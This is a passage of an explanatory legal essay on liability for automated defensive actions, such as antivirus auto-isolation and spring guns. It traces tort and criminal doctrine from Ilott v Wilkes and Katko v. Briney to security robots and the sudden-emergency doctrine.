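# Legal standards for automated defensive actions taken without human review

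## What an automated defensive action is and whom the law can judge for it

An automated defensive action is a response to a perceived threat that a system carries out without a person first deciding on the particular case. A spring gun that fires when an intruder trips a wire is an old example. Newer ones include stock exchanges that halt trading after a steep fall in prices, naval guns that shoot at incoming missiles, and security software that disconnects a computer showing signs of an attack. If a human guard hurts the wrong person, a court can ask what the guard saw and believed. With an automated system, nobody held any belief about the case at the time, so the court usually examines the conduct of the people who built the system and set it up.

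### One success and two failures

Microsoft, which sells this kind of security software, has published the timeline of an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company. A user opened a malicious file, and at 09:23:20 an attacker's code began to run on the user's workstation. Two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. By 09:25:02 the software had combined the alerts and selected a response, and at 09:25:28 it finished cutting the workstation off from everything except the security service. The sequence took 128 seconds, and QNET's security staff took no action during it.

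The trigger is the condition, fixed or learned in advance, that sets off the response. At QNET the trigger was a high-confidence verdict that an attacker controlled the device, and the response was isolation. Microsoft puts the threshold for that verdict at "99% precision". Precision is the share of a system's activations that are correct, so the figure implies roughly one wrong isolation in every hundred. Each wrong isolation is a false activation, a response to something that was not a threat. Precision does not measure missed threats, which are real threats to which the system did not respond. A vendor can raise precision by having the software act only on the most blatant attacks, but the software will then miss more of the less obvious ones.

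In April 2010 the security company McAfee sent its corporate customers an update that made their antivirus software misidentify svchost.exe, a core Windows file, as a virus. According to The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010), the software quarantined the file, and the computers restarted continuously and lost network access, which made them harder to repair. CBS News reported that about a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients without traumas and postponed some elective surgery.

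The missed threat occurred at Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services. On 31 March 2021, its antivirus software detected two tools that ransomware gangs commonly use but did not block them because it was in monitor mode, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review for the HSE's board. Six weeks later, the attacker encrypted systems across the HSE and several hospitals. Staff then decided to switch off every HSE computer system, clinicians went back to pen and paper, and recovery took more than four months. This counts as a missed threat, even though the software detected the tools, because no response followed.

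A third case is hypothetical. Microsoft's automatic isolation currently covers workstations, not servers, but suppose a hospital runs similar software on the server that holds its drug charts. A false alarm triggers the software, and a patient receives the wrong dose while nurses cannot open the charts.

### Three moments for human judgment

In automated defence, a person can exercise judgment when designing and setting the system and after it acts, but not when it acts.

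A lot of judgment goes into the setting. Microsoft lets administrators sort devices into groups and choose an automation level for each, and it recommends the fullest level. Administrators might not guess that the level named "Semi" still permits automatic disruption of an attack without anyone's approval. Only "no automated response" exempts a group from automatic containment, and Microsoft advises customers to use it for a limited number of devices. So in the invented case, the hospital could have exempted the drug-chart server, against the vendor's general advice. Someone at the vendor also decided how much evidence the software needs before it acts.

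Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call this "judgment written in advance" in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal for legal controls on AI agents. They start from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 point that some machines act so quickly and irrevocably that their users cannot gather the facts to intervene before the action is over. The intervention then has to happen at the drafting stage. They compare this to an investor who fixes in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. A trade within those limits is fairly the investor's, even though the investor knew nothing of it when it happened. The comparison works well for deciding whose act it was, but less well for judging whether someone took enough care, because an investor who fixes a price has already settled the main thing that matters about the trade, while an administrator who switches on isolation does not know which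 machine it will hit or what the ward will be doing. Blycha and colleagues accept that a clause drafted in advance can omit something that later matters.

After an automated action, people can examine what happened and sometimes undo it. At QNET the security team could release the workstation by hand, and the isolation would have expired anyway. Microsoft says one purpose of automatic disruption is to give the security team time to deal with the attack fully. In human review, a person examines the particular case and has the power to change the outcome. This can happen before or after the action, and automated defence removes only the review beforehand. Review afterwards is more useful when the harm can be reversed, as when a technician can reconnect a server, than when it can't, as with a wrong dose that has already been given.

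### Fixed triggers, learned triggers and two neighbouring cases

A tripwire is a fixed trigger, and so was McAfee's faulty update, in which the vendor had supplied the pattern that matched the harmless file. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which proposes law reform for England and Wales, describes such rule-based systems as relatively predictable because developers supply the rules and the same input produces the same output. A machine learning model instead derives its own patterns from data, and even its developers may struggle to explain a particular output.

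The difference affects what an injured patient can prove. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reports that McAfee blamed its 2010 failure on a change in its quality assurance environment and offered to pay customers' reasonable repair costs. A patient could point to the one bad file behind that failure. A learned trigger may have no bad line to identify, only a model that is right most of the time. But people still select the data, test the model and set the level of confidence at which it may act, and a court can examine each of those decisions.

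Advice to a human is not an automated defensive action. On 13 May 2021, the day before ransomware encrypted systems at Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), the HSE's security provider emailed HSE staff about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and the staff asked colleagues to restart the servers. Ireland's Department of Health received a similar warning the same day and brought in specialists. PwC found that the software they installed blocked the ransomware on most of the department's systems. People at both organisations chose how to respond, so a court could judge their choices directly.

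A defensive action responds to signs of a present threat, as at QNET, where the attacker's code was already running. This also excludes pre-emptive attacks, which target someone because of what they may do later. Hack-back means responding to a cyberattack by entering or disrupting computers outside the defender's own network. It can still be defensive in this sense, but those computers may belong to third parties.

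### Who can be liable, and on what ground

Nobody can sue or prosecute the software because, as the Law Commission notes, AI systems have no legal personality. A claimant must find a person or company to hold responsible. Most such claims would fall under tort law, the rules on remedies for harm that one person wrongfully causes another. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the United States Congress, describes the main branches of tort law.

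Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. The claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty, that the defendant breached it, that they suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. For the patient with the wrong dose, duty and injury are easy to prove. The argument would be about whether it was careless to let software disconnect that server automatically, or to have no paper copy of the charts, and so a breach. If the server had belonged to an online shop, the claim might have failed before reaching that question, since courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for lost revenue alone.

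Causation also requires that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury. The Law Commission doubts that an AI system's unpredictability would defeat this requirement. Its example is a household robot that injures an infant after passing an enormous number of safety tests. Even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the claimant need not show that anyone foresaw the exact mechanism. The makers may still avoid liability, because they breached no duty if they took all reasonable precautions.

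Strict liability does not depend on how careful the defendant was. In its best-known form, product liability, a commercial seller pays for injuries caused by a defective product, partly because a business can usually bear or insure the loss more easily than the person hurt. The claimant still has to prove a defect, and one false activation from a system that is right 99 times in 100 is not obviously a defect. In Britain, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act does not cover pure software, the barrister Matthew Lavy told the Law Gazette. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does cover standalone software and in certain cases shifts the burden of proof, according to the law firm Freshfields.

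Intentional wrongs, such as battery, require proof that the defendant meant to cause the harmful contact. Someone who sets a trap to wound whoever enters may meet this test, but a hospital that installs antivirus software plainly does not. A defendant accused of an intentional wrong may claim a privilege, a legal justification such as self-defence that makes an otherwise wrongful use of force lawful. The law also often allows for a human defender's reasonable mistake, an error about the facts that a sensible person could have made. Both are hard to apply to a machine. The Law Commission points out that where a wrong depends on knowledge, the relevant person's knowledge counts, not what the AI system "knew". The same reasoning seems to apply to a defence that depends on belief, and no person held any belief about the case when the system acted.

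Several parties may be possible defendants. The Law Commission discusses a medical diagnostic system in which a hospital's software comes from one company, runs on a model that a second company trained, and uses data that a third prepared. The healthcare provider probably owes its patients a duty and could stop using the tool, but had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the data may have shaped the system considerably but had no contact with patients. It is unclear what duties the firms further up the supply chain owe. The problem is old. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the classic case of a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the producer rather than the retailer was liable to the drinker.

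In July 2026 a panel of barristers, lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos published the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement binds no court, but the panel is confident that English law can already handle most claims over AI harms. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the panel's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That sounds stricter than the Law Commission's robot example, in which foreseeable harm alone is not enough for liability. Lavy, who led the drafting, acknowledged a possible gap where deploying the system was reasonable but harm still followed. A well-run automated defence would tend to fall into that gap, because its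 operator has taken care but still expects some false activations.

The party that suffers the loss can also be at fault. The Taskforce would let a court reduce damages if a user ignored instructions or failed to step in once errors appeared. If the hospital sued its vendor, the court would also consider the hospital's own settings.

### Rules, standards and what a court might judge

Law regulates conduct by rules or by standards. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule, which a driver has either kept or broken. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) contrast it with a grocery store's duty to clean up spills. The law sets no fixed time limit for the cleanup. It applies a reasonableness standard, which tests whether the store took the care that the circumstances called for. Such a standard mixes fact and value. An earlier survey that Patel and colleagues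 build on found that people place the reasonable amount of something between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. The result also depends heavily on the comparator, which is the person, group or system against which a court measures the conduct.

Negligence law judges a fixed trigger, which is a rule, by a standard of reasonableness. The engineer has to turn "reasonable" into a number before knowing the circumstances, and the judge later assesses that number knowing all of them. A model that could weigh the circumstances itself might reduce this mismatch, but there is little evidence so far. Patel and colleagues put 25 questions about reasonable quantities to 26 AI language models and 500 people. The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but were more uniform, and the models occasionally treated a variable standard as an invariant rule. The questions were short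 and came without context, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would handle a real alarm on a ward.

Should the law judge the choice made by the person who set up the system, the rule the system follows, the single outcome, or the system's record over many cases? Suppose the hospital's software isolates 1,000 machines over several years at 99 per cent precision. About 990 of those isolations respond to real attacks, and about ten cut off healthy machines, including the drug-chart server.

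The patient has a strong case if the court judges the single outcome, since the server was healthy and the isolation led to an injury. The hospital looks good if the court judges the software's record, but the 99 per cent figure doesn't show how many attacks the software missed or how much harm its ten errors did. A court that examined the rule would want to know why the software needed no more evidence to disconnect a drug-chart server than to disconnect a receptionist's computer. If the court judged the setter, the hospital could reply that it followed the vendor's recommended setting, and that exempting the server would have left it open to the kind of attack that the HSE suffered. The patient's lawyer would answer that the vendor wrote its advice for customers in general, and that only the hospital knew what was on that server.

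## Traps and other devices that use force while the owner is absent

Long before any defence ran on software, courts hearing spring-gun cases had to choose whether to judge the person who set the gun, the rule for when it fired, or the outcome. An owner who rigs a gun to a tripwire may have a right to shoot some of the people who could walk into it, but certainly not all of them, and he is absent when it fires.

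### English law from spring guns to a spiked weight

In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), the Court of King's Bench refused damages to a man who entered a wood knowing that it contained spring guns and trod on a wire. The judges accepted that a landowner who warned trespassers he would shoot them still had no right to do so. They treated the spring gun differently because the trespasser knew of it and took the risk, and one judge described the firing as the trespasser's own act. Bohlen and Burns rejected this reasoning in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (1926), an article that American courts later drew on. They argued that a trespasser who walks among spring guns hopes to miss the wires, much as one who defies an armed owner hopes that the owner will relent, and that neither has agreed to be shot.

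The ruling caused such a protest that Parliament reversed it in 1827, making it an offence to set spring guns and man-traps. According to the Court of Appeal's *Cockburn, R v* (2008), landowners had set these devices because hunger after the Napoleonic Wars drove people to trespass in search of food. A year after the Act, the Court of Common Pleas decided *Bird v Holbrook*, which concerned an earlier injury. A spring gun had shot a man who went into a walled garden after a stray fowl. There was no notice of the gun, and he won damages. Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in *Ilott*, treated the missing notice as evidence that the owner probably wanted to hurt trespassers, since an owner who wanted to deter them would have told them about the gun.

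Section 31 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861 re-enacted the ban and is still in force. It covers anyone who sets a spring gun, man-trap or "other engine" calculated to kill or inflict grievous bodily harm, if he intends it to do so or if it may do so. The offence is complete once the trap is in place, even if no one is hurt. The section exempts vermin traps and engines used inside a dwelling house to protect it between sunset and sunrise. These exceptions apply only to this offence, so a householder could still face a murder charge or a claim for damages if a spring gun shot the wrong person.

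Courts have had to decide what else counts as an engine. In *R v Munks*, reported in 1964, a man who wanted to keep his wife out of the house ran electric wires to the French window, so that anyone opening it from outside risked a severe shock. The prosecution more or less conceded that spring guns and man-traps are mechanical. The court held that an engine must be a mechanical contrivance and that the wires did not qualify.

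Nigel Cockburn hung a heavy steel plate, with about 20 four-inch nails welded to it, from the roof frame of his shed and wired it to the door. In July 2006 an army officer who was lawfully investigating the property pushed the door open. He held an arm across his face, and a nail went into the arm. Cockburn's lawyer argued that the plate fell by gravity alone and so was not a machine, just as the wires in *Munks* were not. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because pressure on a wire had set a mechanism moving. It also doubted the prosecution's concession in *Munks*, and said that even a deep pit with spikes at the bottom would be a man-trap.

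The jury had acquitted Cockburn of wounding with intent to do grievous bodily harm, but it could still convict him under section 31, where it was enough that he recognised the risk of death or grievous harm. *Munks* remains good law, so whether section 31 applies depends partly on how the trap works. A motorised arm that struck an intruder would surely be an engine, but a device that only gave shocks might fall outside the section, however dangerous it was.

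### An Iowa farmhouse and a Californian garage

The best-known American case, *Katko v. Briney* (1971), concerned an Iowa farmhouse that had stood empty for ten years. Edward and Bertha Briney had boarded up its doors and windows and put up "no trespass" signs, but intruders kept breaking in. According to Chief Justice Moore's opinion, in June 1967 the couple tied a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed at stomach height, then lowered the barrel to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning of the gun, and nobody could see it from outside. Edward testified that he did it "because I was mad and tired of being tormented", but did not intend to injure anyone.

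A month later Marvin Katko broke in with a friend to look for old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the shot blew away much of his lower right leg. He spent 40 days in hospital and was left with a permanent deformity. His medical bills and lost earnings came to about $3,600. The jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation, which could also cover pain and future disability, and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the judgment but did not decide whether punitive damages are proper in such a case, because the Brineys' lawyers had not raised the point at trial. Katko was fined $50 for larceny and sentenced to 60 days in jail, but was paroled from the jail sentence.

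The trial judge had told the jury that a spring gun is justified only against a trespasser who is committing a violent or capital felony or endangering human life. Moore found overwhelming authority for this rule. Justice Larson, the only dissenter, objected that the jury never had to decide what Briney intended. Briney had testified that he thought the lowered gun would only scare an intruder. Larson would have held him liable if he had meant the gun to kill or seriously injure, or if he had been negligent, but doubted that the injury alone should make him liable. Briney's failure to explain why he had used a live shell and aimed it at leg height weakens that argument in this case.

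*People v. Ceballos* (1974) is a criminal case that the California Supreme Court decided unanimously, in an opinion by Justice Burke. Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo, California, and kept about $2,500 worth of property in it. Thieves took some tools in March 1970, and in May Ceballos found a bent lock and pry marks on the garage doors. The next day he mounted a loaded .22 pistol that would fire if a door opened several inches. Two days later, while he was out, two unarmed boys aged 15 and 16, who had tried the garage before, came back. The older boy, Stephen, removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door, and the bullet hit him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the judge put him on probation.

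Ceballos argued that Stephen was committing burglary, that a homeowner who was present could lawfully shoot a burglar, and that a homeowner could do with a pistol on a wire whatever he could lawfully do in person. Burke rejected the third claim for criminal cases, and held that the argument would fail even if that claim were accepted. California's definition of burglary had become so broad that it included walking into a shop to steal. Deadly force was lawful only against a burglary that threatened death or serious injury, or was reasonably believed to, and there was nobody in the garage for Stephen to threaten.

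### Two rules for devices

Most earlier American courts had accepted the in-person rule that Ceballos relied on, which allows an owner to do by device whatever he could lawfully do in person. The rule appears in section 85 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts often follow the Restatements but do not have to. Section 85 protects the owner only if the actual intrusion would have entitled him to use that degree of force in person.

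The in-person rule depends on what an owner may do in person, which is itself disputed. An Alabama court denied damages to a burglar shot by a spring gun at a shop door, because it thought a shopkeeper could defend his shop as he could his home. In *United States v. Gilliam*, a spring gun killed a man breaking into a goose house at night. Bohlen and Burns report that the court extended the protection of the adjacent dwelling to the goose house, and so found the killing justified. Bohlen and Burns preferred to limit deadly force to occupied dwellings, where a burglar endangers people. The second Restatement more broadly allows deadly force where necessary to stop a felony that involves breaking into a dwelling, but Burke openly declined to follow it on that point.

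The Model Penal Code, which the same Institute drafted as a pattern for state legislatures, takes another approach in section 3.06(5). Hawaii enacted a version of it in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Use of force for the protection of property*. A person who uses a device to protect property can claim the justification only on three conditions:

- The device is not designed to cause death or serious bodily injury, or known to create a substantial risk of causing it.
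- Given what the defendant believes about the situation, it is reasonable to use that particular device to keep people out.
- People customarily use such a device for the purpose, or the defendant takes reasonable care to tell probable intruders about it.

Barbed wire easily meets the conditions. A shotgun rigged to a tripwire fails the first one, no matter who opens the door. According to the official commentary, this changed Hawaii's law, which had let an owner use a device to do anything he could have done in person. The commentary describes the Code as forbidding deadly devices "under any circumstances", which goes a little beyond the text. The text covers devices that protect property and leaves the defence of people to other sections.

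The two rules lead to the same result in *Katko* but differ when the intruder is a real danger to life. Suppose a man with a knife breaks into a house to kill the sleeping family, and a hidden shotgun shoots him first. Under the in-person rule, the owner is not liable to him. Under the Model Penal Code rule, the owner cannot justify the gun as protection for his property and would need a defence under the sections on protecting people.

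Tort law has since moved towards the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute's *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026) announced the relevant volume of the third Restatement, part of a series that will replace the second when complete. One of the drafters remarked that privileges such as the defence of property, which had sparse and dated case support, had begun to look "a bit long in the tooth". Under the wording the Institute circulated in 2020, the privilege to protect property by mechanical device excludes any device whose use is intended or likely to cause serious bodily harm. The Institute's members approved a later draft of the section in 2021. A heading in the 2019–2020 drafts adds that most cases of harm from mechanical devices belong in negligence, where a court would examine how much care the person who set the device took.

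### Why the absent owner cannot plead a reasonable mistake

A householder who shoots a harmless stranger in the dark may escape liability if the mistake was reasonable, but this protection for in-person force does not extend to the owner of a spring gun. The reasoning for this distinction comes mainly from *State v. Green*, a 1921 South Carolina case about a spring gun in an empty house.

A householder who pleads mistake must show that he believed he was in danger and that a person of ordinary firmness and reason would have believed the same in the circumstances. If the intruder behaved suspiciously enough, an absent owner might be able to show that such a person would have believed it. But he cannot show that he believed it himself, because he had no belief about this intruder and can say only what he would have believed if he had been there.

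Bohlen and Burns explain why the law should not accept, in place of an actual belief, what the owner would have believed had he been present. Requiring an actual belief protects innocent people, because an owner who is present may notice that the figure at the window is a neighbour's son, even if a reasonable person could have missed it. Under a hypothetical test, the absent owner would be excused for a mistake he might not have made, even though the visitor had no chance of being recognised. Under section 85, the test is therefore what the intruder actually was, and the owner bears the risk that the intruder was harmless.

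Bohlen and Burns at first found it odd that an owner would be liable if a trap injured an innocent visitor, but not if a watchman had honestly mistaken the same visitor for a burglar. They concluded that the difference was sound because the watchman might have realised the visitor was innocent. They were less sure about a gun that protects people asleep in an occupied house and is set only at hours when an innocent visitor is extremely unlikely. They compared a visitor shot by such a gun to a bystander hit by a carefully aimed shot during lawful self-defence. The shooter is not liable to that bystander unless he created an undue risk. They admitted that no decision supported the comparison.

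This rule is harsh but workable in tort, because an owner who wants a spring gun can have one and pay damages for the harmless people it hits. In criminal law, an owner must be able to know beforehand what he may do, and the in-person rule makes that impossible. If two owners fix identical guns to identical doors, and a murderer opens one door and a firefighter opens the other, only the second owner is guilty under that rule, though both did the same thing with the same knowledge. Burke refused to apply the in-person rule to crimes, adopting the Model Penal Code drafters' description of the problem, that "liability depends upon fortuitous results".

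Criminal law sometimes lets luck affect how serious an offence is. A drunk driver who kills someone faces a graver charge than one who gets home safely, though both have broken the law by driving drunk. Under the in-person rule, however, luck would decide whether the owner had committed any offence. The English offence avoids this by punishing the setting of the trap, and the Model Penal Code rule comes close to doing so, since it depends on what the device is and what its user knows and believes.

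### When the force has to be necessary

Defensive force is lawful only if it is necessary, and a court could assess necessity as of the day the owner set the device or the moment it fired. The result can depend on which the court chooses. In Katko v. Briney, Briney could reasonably argue that force was necessary on the day he set the spring gun, because he had already tried locks, boards and signs and had complained repeatedly to the sheriffs of two counties. When the gun fired, however, a shout would probably have been enough to make Katko leave.

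Under the in-person rule, the relevant moment is when the device fires, because the rule depends on what the owner could lawfully have done if he had been present. In *State v. Beckham*, a 1924 Missouri case, a spring gun killed a 17-year-old burglar at a refreshment stand that held less than six dollars' worth of property. The judge observed that if the owner had been there and shot the burglar, a jury might have seen no need to kill him until he had at least got inside. Hawaii's second condition applies to an earlier moment, the defendant's decision to use the device. The draft third Restatement similarly requires that the type of device be reasonably necessary to keep intruders out.

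Bohlen and Burns thought that a strict test of whether force was necessary at the moment of firing would make spring guns useless even in an occupied house, because any spring gun may fire too early or at a burglar who would have run away. They therefore did not require the owner to prove that it was necessary to shoot the particular intruder, as long as the intruder was in fact a burglar. For barbed wire, they accepted judging the force as of when the owner put up the fence. The force of a fence cannot be adjusted to each trespasser, but the scratches are only slightly worse than what the owner could lawfully inflict in person, and he has no other practical way to guard a long boundary.

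It seems right that the later date, when the device goes off, should matter more as the possible injury gets worse. When an owner sets a device, he can know only who usually comes to the place. That knowledge may justify scratching someone who turns out to be harmless, but it is much too little to justify maiming him. Separately, an owner who had weeks to plan has a weaker claim to the allowance the law makes for people in emergencies.

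### Posner's economic case against a flat rule

The *Katko* verdict caused a public outcry in Iowa, and the state legislature narrowly defeated a bill to authorise deadly force in defence of property. The legal scholar Posner (1971) discussed the case in *Killing or Wounding to Protect a Property Interest* while the appeal was pending. He thought it would be a mistake either to ban spring guns entirely or to allow them without restriction.

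Posner's argument starts from *Bird v Holbrook*, where the defendant grew valuable tulips and the man injured by his spring gun was chasing a neighbour's peahen. Growing tulips and keeping fowl are both useful, but here they conflicted. Posner wanted a rule that would minimise the total loss from theft, spending on guards and walls, and injuries to trespassers. Under a total ban, an owner must put up with theft or give up the activity if the police are far away and a watchman would cost more than the goods are worth. But if spring guns are lawful everywhere, people get shot while fetching their animals. Posner therefore favoured a reasonableness standard, under which a court would consider the property's value and location, the warning given, how deadly the device was, and what other protection would have cost.

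A common reply is that life and limb cannot be weighed against property in the same calculation. Bohlen and Burns held that society's interest in the first differs in kind from its interest in the second. Getzler (2006), in *Use of Force in Protecting Property*, similarly finds it hard to see property as worth defending by force when nobody is in danger, although he notes that the law sometimes treats an owner's property as part of his person. Posner's supporters can answer that people trade safety against money all the time, as when a town chooses a cheaper road junction. That answer is weaker than it looks, because the town does not want anyone to crash, whereas a spring gun protects property only by wounding people or making them fear that it will.

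Posner's standard would also have done little for the Brineys, who used a hidden gun to guard old furniture and household goods in an uninhabited house. Edward admitted that he wanted to keep the element of surprise, so the gun could not deter burglars until it had shot one. An owner with valuable goods in a remote place and large signs on the fence would have the best case under Posner's standard, but signs do not help a small child or a firefighter in smoke.

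The standard is also harder for an owner to apply than for a court. The owner has to weigh the five factors before he installs a device, and he is a poor judge of what his own property is worth compared with a stranger's safety. A flat ban on deadly devices is easy to follow, and it burdens owners less than it did in 1971 because cameras and remote alarms now protect many places that once needed a watchman. Posner's argument is still persuasive for devices that cannot seriously injure anyone, for which the Model Penal Code itself uses a reasonableness test.

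### A security robot that can recognise, warn and hold back

Burke condemned deadly devices as "without mercy or discretion". Some machines now have something like discretion. Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, revisited *Katko* to consider security robots. A hypothetical robot guarding an empty warehouse at night can recognise a child or a firefighter. It tells strangers to leave, and if they stay, it escalates from lights and a siren to blocking their way, and finally to a blow that could break bones.

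Burke's first premise was that deadly devices endanger children, firefighters and police officers as well as burglars. This is a claim about error rates, so better perception can weaken it a great deal. In *Pierce v. Commonwealth* (Virginia, 1923), a spring gun killed a policeman who was trying the door of a shoe repair shop. A robot that recognised his uniform would have spared him. Recognition would have helped less in *Ceballos*, where the 16-year-old with the crowbar was both a child and a burglar, because somebody would still have had to decide beforehand how the robot should treat such a person.

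His second premise was that an owner who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary. Graduated force largely resolves this concern, and the robot may judge the need for force better than a frightened householder. But in the empty warehouse, accurate perception would only confirm that no life is at risk, and Burke would not have allowed even a human owner to use deadly force there. A watchman could defend his own life if the burglar swung a crowbar at him, but a burglar who swings it at the robot is only damaging property. The last level of force therefore has no lawful use in the warehouse, and the owner should remove it.

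Lack of warning is the easiest fault to fix. A spoken order to leave serves the same purpose as the request that Hawaii normally requires before an owner uses force, and signs at the gate would meet Hawaii's notice condition. But a warning cannot make excessive force lawful. Under the first Restatement, in a passage that Moore quoted, an owner could not gain a privilege to install a deadly device by giving notice of it. The robot's owner would be in the same position as the landowner in *Ilott*, who could not have shot a trespasser in person merely because he had warned that he would.

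A guard who has every right to use force may show mercy, perhaps because the burglar is crying. The law does not require mercy, so a robot's lack of it cannot by itself make the robot's force unlawful. Mercy does, however, reduce the number of people who get hurt. An engineer could copy part of this effect by making the robot hold back in doubtful cases, though more thieves would escape. Burke also quoted an older judgment that called killing by such devices "brutally savage and inhuman". Better perception would not answer that objection, but a court would struggle to turn the objection into a test.

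An occupied house is a harder case because deadly force may be lawful there. The treatise section *§ 20.04 Spring Guns* reports the argument that a spring gun is only the occupant's agent. It may be especially useful to an old or infirm occupant because it stops the intruder before any confrontation. Suppose 100 harmless people enter occupied houses in circumstances that look dangerous. Spring guns would shoot all 100, while human guards might shoot ten and robots might shoot five. If the guards' mistakes were reasonable, their employers would pay nothing. Under the in-person rule, the robots' owners would pay for all five shootings. A householder who cared only about legal costs might therefore prefer human guards, even though they would shoot twice as many harmless people.

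That is a serious argument for letting the owner of a good robot plead reasonable mistake. *Green* refused the plea because a device gives the visitor no chance of being recognized, and the robot does give him one. But *Green* also required that somebody actually believe in the danger, and a high score from a classifier is not obviously a belief. There is also a practical objection, because a guard who makes an unreasonable mistake can be sued or prosecuted himself, whereas nobody can sue the robot. If its owner could plead the robot's mistake, some victims would have no claim against anyone unless they could prove that the owner or manufacturer had been careless. Making the owner pay compensates the five victims and gives him a reason to look for a robot that shoots fewer people by mistake.

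The Model Penal Code rule leaves less room for argument. Its first condition concerns the risk of death or serious injury to anyone, including burglars. A robot designed to break bones in defence of property would fail this condition even if it never mistook a firefighter for a thief. Without the last level of force, the robot could meet the condition, and the remaining argument would be about whether using the robot was reasonable.

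Good testing could also make the owner's position worse. Briney could say that he never expected to hurt anyone, but the buyer of a tested robot may have a data sheet listing the expected number of wrongful injuries. Under section 31, as the Court of Appeal explained it, a jury may convict someone who recognised that his trap risked death or grievous bodily harm. The manufacturer's figures would be very strong evidence that the owner recognised that risk.

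## Whether a response programmed in advance can claim the allowance made for emergencies

Negligence law makes an allowance for people who must act in an emergency. The owner of a spring gun could hardly claim it, because he had weeks to plan. The maker of a car that brakes by itself seems to have a better claim, since the car faces real emergencies and may have less than a second to respond.

### What the allowance is for

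In *Bello v Transit Auth. of N.Y. City* (2004), the New York Appellate Division upheld the dismissal, without a trial, of a five-year-old girl's claim for an injury on a bus. A man who had repeatedly got on and off the bus left a large bag behind, and it began to tick. One passenger screamed that there was a bomb and told the driver to stop. The driver braked suddenly in the middle of the street, and the girl, whose mother had just pulled her out of her seat, stumbled and hurt her head.

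The sudden-emergency doctrine, as the court stated it, covers people who face a sudden and unexpected situation that they did not create. The situation must either leave them little or no time to reflect or reasonably disturb them so much that they decide quickly without weighing the alternatives. They are not negligent if they acted reasonably in that context, even if the choice later proves wrong. The court did not regard this as an exception to the ordinary duty of care. Section 9 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) similarly treats an unexpected emergency that requires a rapid response as one of the circumstances a court considers in judging the conduct. Even so, according to a passage quoted in *Young v. Clark*, a 1991 Colorado case, the doctrine can protect a decision that no reasonable person could have made after due deliberation.

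Courts keep the allowance narrow. In Maine, *Hixon v. Mathieu* (1977) denies it to anyone who had enough time, "even though very brief", for deliberate action. Courts also deny it to people who should have expected the hazard. In *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013), a driver hit a patch of ice and slid into an oncoming car. The Colorado Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have instructed the jury on sudden emergencies, because the driver regularly used that stretch of road and knew it might be icy.

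The Colorado court then abolished the instruction for all negligence cases, as courts in Arkansas, Nebraska, New Mexico and some other states had already done. It thought the instruction only repeated the general test of reasonable care, and drew the jury's attention to what happened during and after the emergency instead of to the whole course of events. Jurors in those states may still consider that a driver had only a second to react.

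### Two seconds on a doorsill

American constitutional law makes a similar allowance for police officers. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), officers mistook a diabetic man having an insulin reaction for a suspect, and handcuffed and injured him. The US Supreme Court held that courts must judge force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and must allow for the "split-second judgments" officers often have to make in circumstances that are "tense, uncertain, and rapidly evolving". This test applies to government officers under the Fourth Amendment, not to a private company's software, but the reason for the allowance is much the same as in *Bello*.

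In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. Barnes started to drive away, and Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car. Two seconds later he fired the first of two shots, and Barnes died. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix could reasonably have feared for his life, and ruled for him. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this moment-of-threat rule. Justice Kagan wrote that the moment of the shooting will often matter most, but that courts must also consider relevant earlier events.

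If a court can consider the minutes before an officer's shot, it would be strange to ignore the months that engineers spent on an automatic response. But *Barnes* only partly supports this argument. Kagan had in mind mostly earlier events that explain how a reasonable officer would have understood the final moments. She expressly left open whether it counts against an officer that he created the danger himself, for instance by stepping onto the doorsill. That question is closer to the designer's position, because designers are usually faulted for an earlier choice that made the later harm likely.

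### The argument that the designer had time

Milton Rivera was standing near the edge of a New York subway platform when he staggered and fell in front of an arriving train, which killed him. Petersen recounts in *Rivera v. New York City Transit Authority* that a jury found for Rivera's widow after the trial judge refused to instruct it on emergencies. New York's highest court ordered a new trial in 1991 because there was evidence that the train operator had faced an emergency.

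Suppose a driverless train's software brakes too late to avoid hitting someone who has fallen from a platform. The engineers knew that people fall from platforms, and they had years to decide how fast a train should enter a station and what its sensors should look for. The law makes an allowance for emergencies because a person in one has no time to think. The engineers had time, so their programmed response should get no allowance.

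The cases support the first premise well. *Bello* contrasts a person in an emergency with one who "has had a full opportunity to reflect", and *Hixon* withdraws the allowance after even a brief chance to deliberate. The doctrine's other ground, that the person was too disturbed to think clearly, does not apply to software either.

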